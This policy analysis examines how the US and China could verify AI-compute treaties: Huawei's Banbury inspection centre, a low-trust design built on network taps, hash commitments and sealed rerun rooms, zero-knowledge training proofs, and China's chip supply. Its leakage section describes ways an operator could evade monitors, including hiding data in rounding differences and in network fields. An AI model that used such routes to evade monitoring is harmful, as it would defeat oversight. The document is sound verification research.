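China's acceptance didn't fully last. Under procurement guidelines reported in 2024, government agencies were to move away from foreign processors and operating systems, and the approved operating systems were all Chinese. The discovery of a backdoor doesn't seem to have prompted the change. By then China had alternatives, which it had been funding all along. Beijing might well treat American verification hardware the same way, accepting it only until Chinese companies can supply a substitute.

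#### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

Britain went furthest with inspection. In 2010 Huawei opened and funded a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearances examined the company's equipment for telephone and internet networks. From 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official reported on the centre's work each year.

The inspectors had the source code, but they struggled to prove that it was the code running in British networks. Huawei's build process was so untidy that compiling the same source didn't reliably produce the same binary. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. The following year it reported serious engineering faults, including one product that contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions, some of them old and known to be insecure. During 2018 the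 centre told network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. British cybersecurity officials didn't think the Chinese state had caused the faults.

Huawei's case suggests that inspection might not settle whether a vendor has hidden a backdoor. Inspectors had privileged access for nearly a decade and found no deliberate backdoor, but they did find many accidental flaws that an attacker could use just as well. Inspectors of Nvidia's firmware would very likely find flaws too, and Chinese officials would have to decide whether each one was a mistake. They could avoid the worst problem of the Huawei inspections by asking Nvidia to make its builds reproducible before inspections began.

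Britain stopped accepting Huawei's 5G equipment in July 2020, when the government banned new purchases from the end of that year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The stated reason was a change in US sanctions and had little to do with the centre's findings. In May, Washington had tightened the sanctions to stop Huawei from obtaining chips made with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and British officials didn't believe they could manage the security risks of equipment with such an uncertain supply chain.

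## Monitoring devices that need no chip trusted by both sides

Nobody can yet prove that an advanced chip has no hidden functions, so some researchers want a verification system that works without such proof. The fullest design is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* by Naci Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival governments could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. He thinks AI researchers should largely stop trying to build such electronics.

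In his design, each government brings computers that it trusts and the other doesn't, and each can see everything the other's machines send out. The only parts that both have to trust are simple enough to inspect, whereas a flexHEG would need a processor that both trusted. The most important of these parts is the optical splitter, which divides the light in one fibre between two. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, with no transistors or firmware. Other parts let light through in one direction only. Either government could remove one of these parts without warning and examine it in a laboratory.

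Cankaya also assumes that a cheating government wants to stay hidden. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Inspectors can check at random instead of examining everything, because one successful check is enough to catch a cheating government.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a data centre in China answers a chatbot user's question, and the United States is the inspecting state. Guards and sensors make sure that all traffic in and out of the building goes through fibres that both governments know about.

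1. The question arrives by fibre, and Chinese equipment removes the encryption that protected it on the internet. A splitter then copies the light. One copy goes to the AI chips and the other to an American monitoring device.
2. The AI chips produce an answer, which leaves through the same link. The American device gets a copy of that too.
3. The device turns the traffic into hash commitments, each covering a batch of data, and sends out only those. It has fixed circuits and no software, and it can't tell a chatbot's answer from a file transfer.
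4. Another splitter gives China a copy of whatever the device sends. Chinese computers recompute the hashes from their own record of the traffic, so anything extra shows up as a mismatch.
5. Chinese equipment receives the hashes and sends them on to Washington at times of its own choosing, which removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself. Washington doesn't trust that equipment, so a further splitter lets the American device confirm that the hashes went out unaltered.
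6. China stores the traffic, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
7. Weeks later, Washington picks some hashes at random and sends its selection in through a one-way link. The hash that covers the chatbot question is among them.
8. China passes the stored traffic, the model and the details needed to repeat the work into a sealed room inside the data centre. The room holds at least three computers, one trusted by each government and one from a third party. They check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the work and test whether it followed the rules.
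9. The computers compare their results. If they agree, an agreed verdict leaves the room and nothing else does. When all is well, the verdict can be as little as the hashes that Washington asked about.

China fails the audit outright if it can't produce data that match a chosen hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, either China described the work falsely or something broke, and the two governments have to investigate. If the computers in the room produce different results from one another, no verdict leaves the room, and the governments have to investigate that too.

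*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the equipment at the data centre's boundary in more detail. An operator could smuggle out the results of secret work in the fields of network messages that the sender can fill in freely. The equipment therefore overwrites those fields, using random numbers where security requires unpredictable values. The two governments generate these numbers jointly through hash commitments, as they could for attestation requests, so neither can choose them.

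### Size and cost

The monitoring device doesn't have to be especially fast, because a chatbot's users send and receive mostly text. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells. If each GPU produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, the data centre produces 200 million. Sending every token separately, at about 200 bytes each with packaging, would take 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, a second. They conclude that 400 gigabits a second (Gb/s) should be enough, and that network equipment costing a couple of thousand dollars can already process twice that.

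Storing a year of this traffic would take about 1,260 petabytes. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, which is about $30 million for 100,000 chips. The disks alone would use up most of that $30 million, although the operator could greatly shrink the records by not storing the repetitive packaging. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that network taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost. Taps inside the data centre are harder, because the chips exchange far more data with each other than with users.

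*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports tests of how fast ordinary equipment can do the hashing. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with a link running close to 400 Gb/s when each packet held at least 1,500 bytes, but fell behind with much smaller packets. An Nvidia network processor, the BlueField-3, levelled off at about 162 Gb/s.

These results are less encouraging for Cankaya's design than they first appear. The 100,000-GPU calculation assumes that each packet carries one message of about 200 bytes, and the server fell behind with packets in that size range. The data centre could make packets larger by putting several messages in each. The functions that performed best also depend on a secret key. China has to recompute every hash, which requires the key, but these functions don't reliably stop someone who knows the key from swapping the data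 behind a hash. BLAKE3, which Amodo could run without a key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a $4,000 reprogrammable chip could run a standard hash function, SHA-3, at about 410 Gb/s using 13% of its circuits. Amodo plans to explore that type of chip.

### What clean audits would show

If auditors find no violations in 300 random audits, they can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of the recorded work, by the same sampling formula that applies to chip inspection. With 3,000 clean audits, the figure falls to 0.1%. The number of audits needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, which is the main reason the system could be affordable.

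One per cent is a tight enough limit for a single data centre under the example rule, because 1,000 chips out of 100,000 would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. But a country that hid 1% at each of 20 such data centres and pooled the work could reach that total in under five months. Governments would probably want thousands of audits at each site. They would also have to sample jobs in proportion to the computation each job used, or an operator could hide one enormous job among millions of small ones.

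Audits cover only traffic that crossed the boundary, and a training run sends very little out until the finished model leaves. The operator in the earlier example declares a 60-day run, trains for another 37 days and calls the extra time customer service. To support that claim, it needs 37 days' worth of answers to customers, and a random audit could rerun any of them. Producing answers that pass the audit would occupy its chips for about 37 days, leaving no computing time for the secret training.

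The operator could instead say that the chips were idle. For that case, Cankaya suggests an optional check in which an inspecting device fills a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces back within a short deadline. A machine still holding a secret model has no room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere takes measurably longer. Clearing the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and clearing their disks hours. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that the timing is precise enough to tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

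### The sealed room

The sealed room worries the inspected state most, because a foreign computer works there on the state's actual models and customers' data. Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. A system called CIVET analysed detector readings from the warheads and showed inspectors only whether each warhead passed.

A large AI model needs much faster computers than a warhead test does, and fast chips are too complex to trust. Cankaya proposes dividing the work. Each government has a small, simple computer that it can check thoroughly. That computer gives an ordinary AI chip the calculation but not the answer that the inspected state claims to have produced. A tampered chip therefore can't copy the claimed answer and can match it only by doing the calculation.

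The rerun also has to match the original result to the last digit. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Reproducing a model's answer in the room requires the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. In normal service, only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log only that one continuously.

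The room could be as small as three server racks, which makes it much easier to guard than a whole data centre. Its computers need to differ enough that a single flaw can't affect them all. The choice of host is partly diplomatic. If the room is inside the data centre, no secrets leave the building, even encrypted, but every site needs its own guarded room.

### Confidential computing and zero-knowledge proofs

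Confidential computing would do the same job with much less construction, because the inspecting state's program would run on the operator's own machines. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes confidential computing as one way to show that the model in use is the one that outside testers evaluated.

However, using it between Washington and Beijing brings back the problems of Nvidia's keys and physical attacks. Cankaya doubts that rival governments will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

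A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a foreign computer. China would prove that a stored answer came from the declared model, and Washington would check the proof at home without seeing the model or the answer. But these proofs are slow to produce. According to Cankaya, one system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

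Random sampling makes even proofs this slow practical. One GPU takes 803 seconds per proof, so it can complete about 108 a day. Cankaya calculates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 of them and produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, a verifier could be 95% confident that violations made up less than 0.028% of requests, although the proofs covered only one request in 1.6 million. For a model 100 times larger, he expects the same assurance to take about 1,000 GPUs, or 0.5% of the total.

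Existing proof systems have another weakness. They work with whole numbers and round differently from the chips, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

### Proving a training run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way around the rounding problem and applies it to training, which matters more for the example rule. Before the run, the developer publishes hash commitments to its data, the starting model and a description of the training procedure. During the run, it keeps publishing hashes of intermediate results, while network taps independently record the data passing between servers.

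The auditor then picks a step at random. The developer reruns that step on its own chips and proves that randomly chosen numbers from it came from the declared procedure. Checking 4,605 of these numbers leaves about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the results.

The proofs can also carry a running total of operations. The developer commits to a maximum at the start and can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds it. That is almost exactly what the example rule requires, and it wouldn't reveal the model's design or the data's contents. The proofs cover only the run the developer declares, so inspectors would still need to rule out a second, undeclared run.

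Earlier work put the overhead for such proofs at about 500,000 times the cost of the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cut the developer's extra cost to roughly 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, by proving only small samples. Most of that cost comes from making the training software give identical results every time. The proofs are still slow. Under the researchers' assumptions, proving a single step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours.

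They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, against six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. This comparison makes their approach look better than it should, because the longer figure includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, which go well beyond a proof of concept. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is that nobody has produced such a proof for backpropagation, the stage of training that calculates how to adjust each parameter, even in a model with a million parameters. If there is a fundamental obstacle to doing so, they would have to redesign the whole protocol.

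The method doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, or mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters for each token. The second gap matters for an agreement with China because the paper's two examples of such models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are both Chinese.

Zero-knowledge proofs also do not remove the need for monitoring devices. Without an independent record from the network taps, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place. The proofs could replace the sealed room, but inspectors would still need access to the data centre to install and guard the taps.

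### What can still leak

Some leaks would help an operator get the results of secret work out of the data centre, and others would help the inspecting state steal secrets.

| Route | Who could use it | Estimated size | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small variations in a model's answers | A cheating operator | Up to about 40 million bits a second with 200,000 GPUs | Exact reruns |
| Pretended hardware failures | A cheating operator | About 1,000 bits a day | Watch the failure rate |
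| Radio, sound and power lines | A cheating operator | Cankaya's aim is below a few thousand bits a second | Shielding, filters and jamming |
| Hashes of very short messages | A spying inspecting state | The content of those messages | Hash more data at a time |
| Deliberate faults in the sealed room | A spying inspecting state | One bit for each fault | An agreed limit on faults |

The first of these is by far the largest. If the computers in the sealed room accept answers that differ slightly from the original because of rounding, an operator can use the permitted differences to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At full capacity, that would send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact reruns would push the figure towards zero, so the system depends heavily on making them work.

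Short messages are a problem because a hash protects only data that nobody can guess. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so Washington could hash every possible one-token message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or covering about 100 packets with each hash, either of which makes guessing impractical.

A fault in the sealed room leaks information because outsiders can see that no verdict came out. The American computer could deliberately give a wrong result whenever the secret bit it was reading was a 1, which would block the verdict and reveal that bit to Washington. If the two governments tolerated ten unexplained faults a day, copying a one-terabyte model this way would take more than two billion years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a month. One bit could also answer a yes-or-no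 question, such as whether a model had trained on military data. China would therefore want to keep keys out of the room, and to limit faults to a few a year if the equipment proved reliable enough.

### Hidden sites, training and honest errors

Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared data centres from their scope, so finding them would still depend on chip tracking and national intelligence. If monitoring made ordinary work slower or more awkward, operators would have another reason to leave chips undeclared.

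Cankaya's version controls what leaves a data centre better than what enters it. Users' questions vary too much for a device to rewrite them without making the service worse, so an operator could disguise instructions for secret work as ordinary requests, but would struggle to get the results out. The design therefore protects well against the theft or secret use of a large model, but less well against work whose value lies in a short answer.

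Training is harder to rerun than a chatbot's answer. One computer can repeat an answer by itself, but each training step starts from the result of the previous one and involves thousands of chips exchanging data. To repeat a step, the inspected state needs an exact copy of the model as it was when the step began. Each copy of the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so 100 consecutive steps take 81 terabytes. Monitoring has to cover either the whole cluster as one unit or the much heavier traffic inside it. Under the first version of an agreement, inspectors might therefore be able to confirm that chips serving customers weren't training anything well before they could confirm that a declared training run was as described.

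Chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting a fault. These errors may be the hardest problem, because nobody can tell from a single wrong number whether someone changed it on purpose. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a training run of ten million GPU-hours.

Suppose one honest job in 1,000 fails to give the same result when rerun, and inspectors check 10,000 jobs a day. They will see about ten mismatches a day from a compliant operator. If the operator also falsifies 0.05% of its jobs, they will see about 15, which could easily happen by chance on a single day. Over a month, they would see about 450 mismatches instead of the expected 300, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. But inspectors can infer cheating only if they know the honest error rate, and an operator planning to cheat might first try to raise the apparent rate.

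Cankaya calls this the attribution problem, and cites the false assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of what happens when governments act on ambiguous technical evidence. He wants the two sides to test the system together until they know its usual errors, and to agree beforehand on how to investigate a detection. He leaves that procedure for others to work out. Until someone does, the claim that one detection is enough to deter cheating is too strong, because the accused government could blame the equipment.

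### Pilots in 2026

Much of the design has not been implemented. Cankaya and colleagues tested their boundary device in a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed required. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Two companies have started putting parts of such systems on real machines. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot reruns AI work and uses a method called DiFR to check whether the output is what the declared model should have produced, allowing for small numerical differences. DiFR is easier to use than exact replay, but a cheating operator could exploit this allowance. Amodo gives no results for the pilot yet, so its hashing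 speeds are the firmest numbers available.

The startup Lucid Computing is concentrating on how monitoring equipment holds up to attack. Its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project to fit such equipment to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. The equipment is meant to show where the chips are, what they are used for and which model is loaded. The institute's own experts will try to defeat it, using a test plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad.

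In its 18-month project, Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10% of benchmark figures, and to detect chips moved without permission and network traffic above an agreed level. It hasn't reported any results. Lucid says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and describes scaling up from two servers to 100,000 chips as unsolved.

Lucid also cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms for rerunning work have advanced well. But the review grades several other parts of the system as "not on track", including the security of the computers that do the rerunning, proof that the taps are correctly installed, and physical security. Nobody had started attacking a complete recomputation system. Outside researchers may be able to speed up progress. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers them free use of a test site in Sunnyvale,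 California, if they commit to publishing what they find, but they aren't guaranteed any AI chips there.

### What remains for American vendors to do

If a system like Cankaya's worked, neither government would have to trust an American chip's reports about itself. China would gain most, as the inspector of data centres in Texas. Nvidia and the operator could still collude on a false attestation, but they would also have to produce traffic that gave the right results when Beijing's own computer reran the work.

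Beijing would also get some protection against American chips in China. A chip that sent out stolen data or its own location would create traffic that the declared work couldn't explain, and Chinese computers at the boundary would record it. Beijing would still fear remote disablement, because the monitoring equipment wouldn't block a trigger hidden in a user's question or built into the chip.

Nvidia's most useful contribution might be documentation rather than signed reports. Exact reruns and zero-knowledge proofs both require knowing exactly how each type of chip rounds numbers and in what order it adds them. Auditors also need to match the data they see on the wires with the steps of a training run, but Nvidia's communication software has no stable public format for this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest three solutions, including a "verifiable" mode provided by the vendor. Beijing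 could test this documentation by running calculations on Nvidia chips it owned and comparing the results, but it couldn't test a promise about who holds a signing key that way.

Attestation could still be useful as a stopgap and as a guide for audits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would let early adopters rely on network cards with signed firmware until physical taps become standard, though they consider the cards too weak against a well-resourced government. Lucid's testbed uses attestation to identify the loaded model. In a treaty, inspectors could use attestations to decide where to carry out extra audits on top of the random ones. False attestations would put the extra audits in the wrong places, but the random ones would be just as likely to catch a violation.

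## Matching mechanisms on Chinese-made chips

Nvidia's documentation helps an inspector only with Nvidia chips, and Chinese companies design a growing share of the chips China uses. How much a vendor-built feature could reveal therefore depends on the mix of chips in Chinese data centres, which outsiders can only estimate.

### What trains and runs Chinese models

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public estimate, puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total, and breaks it down by source. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second.

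| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

The smuggling figure could easily be too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives a median estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The estimate for rented capacity, mostly in Southeast Asia, is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs because of the signal delay over that distance. But a run that stays inside one foreign data centre doesn't need a fast link to China, and Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and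 ByteDance were already training models in the region.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's leading AI companies, still seem to prefer Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). DeepSeek reportedly has about 16,000 Huawei chips, enough to answer its users' requests and do much of the later stages of training, but there is no evidence that it used them for the expensive first stage of training its V4 model.

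The delivery company Meituan is the main exception. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Cunningham finds this technically plausible. The run took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the example rule's limit of 10²⁶. By his figures, 50,000 of Huawei's newest Ascend 950DT chips would take about 49 days to train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which he puts at 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At that pace, the chips would need almost seven months to reach the limit.

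Recent sales are moving towards Chinese makers. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% (678,000 chips) in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's reached 28% (572,000 chips), according to the market researcher IDC, cited in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC didn't say which Nvidia models it had counted, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%, shipments down 44%") points out. An inspector would want to know the models, because hardly any of the Nvidia chips can have been licensed H200s.

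### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January Washington began reviewing export applications one by one. It cleared about ten companies. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) gives the limit as 75,000 chips per company, while James gives it as up to 100,000.

Beijing then held up the deliveries. A US official told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Unnamed sources told Reuters that by early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly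 told companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia chips for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

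Beijing's main motive seems to be avoiding dependence on American technology, but the suspicion raised by the H20 hasn't gone away. When Trump first approved the H200, Asia Times quoted a Chinese writer who wanted the chips checked for backdoors regardless of Nvidia's assurances.

### How much a US-only feature would cover

ChinaTalk's estimates, excluding rented capacity, come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Half of these are Chinese-made. Another quarter are smuggled, and their owners are unlikely to volunteer them for attestation. Some of the legal imports are A100s and A800s, which are older than the H100 and lack its full confidential computing. Legally bought Nvidia chips new enough to sign the reports a treaty would need therefore make up at most about 340,000 H100-equivalents, or 19% of the total.

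The share could rise or fall substantially. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so if Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, the share would rise from 19% to 39%. If it kept them out and Huawei alone added the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026, the share would fall to about 13%. Under an agreement that relied on Nvidia's features, the amount of China's computing power that Washington could monitor would therefore depend on which chips Chinese customs officials let in.

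### What Washington would have to trust in a Huawei chip

Suppose a data centre in Guizhou runs Ascend chips and declares a 60-day training run. Huawei certifies the chips and signs their firmware, and both Huawei and the operator answer to Beijing. Washington would have the same problem checking that declaration as Beijing would have with Nvidia chips in a Texas data centre.

Chinese-made chips also have similar security mechanisms. Huawei's product documents describe secure boot for Ascend hardware, and its Kunpeng server processors have a protected area for sensitive programs. In 2024 Huawei researchers published Ascend-CC, a confidential computing design for Ascend chips. It encrypts the model and data so that the host computer can't read them, and attests to the task the chip is running. Hygon, which built its first server processors on designs licensed from the American company AMD,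 offers a feature called CSV that encrypts virtual machines and can attest to them using Chinese encryption methods.

As with Nvidia's versions, the customer has to trust the maker. Huawei has also published less than Nvidia about how an outsider would check a chip's report. Washington would need Huawei's reference values, certificate system and firmware code, and would ask for them knowing that Britain had found Huawei's software builds untidy.

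American laboratories could at least take some chips apart. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, showed processor dies made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The Commerce Department warned companies in May 2025 that using advanced Chinese AI chips could break US export rules, but it exempted technical analysis, including destructive testing. Laboratories could therefore learn what a standard Ascend looks like, but they would need Beijing's consent to take a random sample from working machines in Guizhou.

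An Ascend chip outside China, for example in a Gulf data centre, may belong to an operator with no loyalty to Beijing, so false reports would require Huawei's help or a physical attack. Washington would worry less about false reports than about Huawei collecting data or shutting down the chips, which is almost exactly what Beijing says about the H20. This case matters little for now because Huawei makes so few chips. American data centres have practically no Huawei chips, so Beijing has no Chinese vendor to rely on when it inspects them.

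### What Beijing could order a vendor to do

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they know about it. The Cybersecurity Law, also in force since 2017, requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security agencies. Neither law mentions backdoors or signing keys. A legal opinion that Huawei commissioned in 2018 concluded that Chinese law doesn't let the government order a company to plant a backdoor.

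The opinion may be right about the text, but it is unlikely to reassure Washington. Apple could refuse the FBI in public and argue its case before a judge. No Chinese company is known to have done anything similar, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Foreign governments can't rule out secret American orders either, but an American company is more likely to resist its government, and outsiders are more likely to hear about it.

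The rules on security flaws are more specific. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported a severe flaw that one of its engineers had found in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Alibaba had told the software's American developers but not the ministry.

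Suppose a treaty were in force and Huawei found a flaw that let an operator under-report operations. Huawei would have to tell Beijing within two days, while Washington might not know until Huawei had fixed the flaw. American law has no equivalent duty to report, but US agencies have a formal process for deciding which of the flaws they discover to keep secret. An agreement would have to ensure that both governments learn of flaws in verification features at the same time, and China would have to write an exception into its rules.

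China's Data Security Law of 2021 could interfere with the reports, because it bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty could grant that approval in advance. Washington should insist on this, because otherwise Beijing could cite the law to stop the reports.

### Three kinds of reciprocity

Neither government would accept checks that apply only to itself, so a mechanism on American chips needs a counterpart on Chinese ones. There are three plausible ways to provide one.

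| Arrangement | Equal intrusion | Equal coverage | Equal ability to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor builds the same feature | Yes, on paper | Only if every vendor takes part | Nearly, once China runs mostly Chinese chips |
| Each state attaches devices to the other's data centres | At each site, but not overall | Yes, at declared sites | Only with more audits for the larger fleet |
| Both implement one open standard | Yes | Only for new chips | Nearly, with fewer places to hide |

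#### The same feature from each vendor

If Nvidia and Huawei both added the same operation counter, each government would receive the same kind of report. But the two companies together sold only 62% of the data-centre AI chips sold in China, according to IDC. The chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, along with Cambricon, Hygon and others, would have to add the counter too. On the American side, Google and Amazon would also have to add it, because both design chips for their own data centres.

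Replacing Nvidia chips in China with Huawei's would also let Beijing fake reports as easily as Washington could. Chinese negotiators might call that fair, but both governments would have weaker evidence than Washington would have had with Nvidia chips in China.

#### Devices on each other's data centres

Network taps and power meters work regardless of who made the chips, so they are the natural choice for a country with chips from a dozen suppliers. They would also detect smuggled chips running in a declared building.

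Rerunning the work is harder on Chinese chips. To match an Ascend chip's rounding, Washington would need either its own Ascend chips or very good documentation from Huawei. Somewhat encouragingly, Meituan says it trained LongCat with deterministic operations, which give the same result each time, although Cunningham notes that nobody can independently verify its account of the run.

Equal treatment at each site would not give equal results because the two fleets differ so much in size. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or about 14 million H100-equivalents, against 1.8 million inside China. If each government ran 300 audits across the other's whole fleet and found no violations, violations could still make up to about 1% of the work. One per cent of the American fleet is about 142,000 H100-equivalents. At the 4 ×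 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed for each in the example rule, these chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 20 days. One per cent of the Chinese fleet would take more than five months.

Beijing should therefore ask for more audits in America than it accepts at home. Limiting both countries to the same amount of hidden computing power would take about 2,400 audits in the United States for every 300 in China. The difference follows from the size of the American fleet, though American companies might call it discriminatory. China would also have a complaint, because each site it opened to inspectors would reveal far more about its programme than an American site of the same size would reveal about America's. A single site with 100,000 H100-equivalents holds more than 5% of China's computing power and less than 1% of America's.

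#### One open standard, built separately

The two governments could agree on what a chip must measure, how it counts operations and how it signs the result, then let each country's companies build the circuits. The security module in ordinary computers developed in roughly this way once the international standard allowed Chinese encryption methods. For AI hardware, a starting point is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022. Anyone can study or reuse the design.

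A shared standard would give both sides' experts one specification to examine and to write mathematical proofs about, and it would spare Beijing from putting an American company's secret code in its data centres. But it wouldn't show that a factory had built the published circuit, or that the circuit monitored everything the chip did. Each government could corrupt its own vendor's version, and chips already installed wouldn't have the circuit.

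Of the three options, attaching devices provides the best evidence because it is the only one that doesn't require either government to trust claims from the other's vendor. The open standard would be a good addition, since auditors could read every maker's records the same way.

### Chips that nobody declares

None of these arrangements provides information about a chip in an unknown building. Washington can use Nvidia's accounts to estimate how many of the company's chips China bought legally. China's own production is harder to estimate, and Epoch AI has to infer it largely from the supply of memory. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

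Inspectors who counted only high-bandwidth memory could miss half of Huawei's 2026 chips. This memory seems convenient to count because most leading AI chips need it, it consists of stacks of memory chips that are difficult to make, and China makes few of these stacks. But Epoch AI thinks that half, 750,000 chips of the 950PR type, probably uses something closer to the ordinary memory found in phones.

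Inspectors could count silicon wafers instead, but small errors would matter. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1% of those, they would miss 600 wafers a month. Each chip in the Ascend 950 series uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, so if half of the dies worked, 600 wafers would yield roughly 21,000 chips. After a year the missing chips would be equivalent to about 126,000 H100s, enough to cross the example limit in 23 days if someone could supply the memory, power and buildings for them. Huawei is also building its own factories, which inspectors would have to find and watch.

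Beijing would have its own reasons to doubt American declarations. Google and Amazon keep most of the chips they design, so those chips don't appear in sales records as Nvidia's do. But TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips in Taiwan, and a single manufacturer is easier to monitor than a growing number of Chinese ones.

### How one draft agreement would count chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that applies the same chip rules to both countries. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the example limit, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training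 LongCat or Kimi K3 would have been illegal under these rules.

The draft's tracking has three parts:

1. Each country finds the chips it already has, using mandatory reports, sales records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
2. The coalition follows new chips from the factory, so that none leaves the monitored supply.
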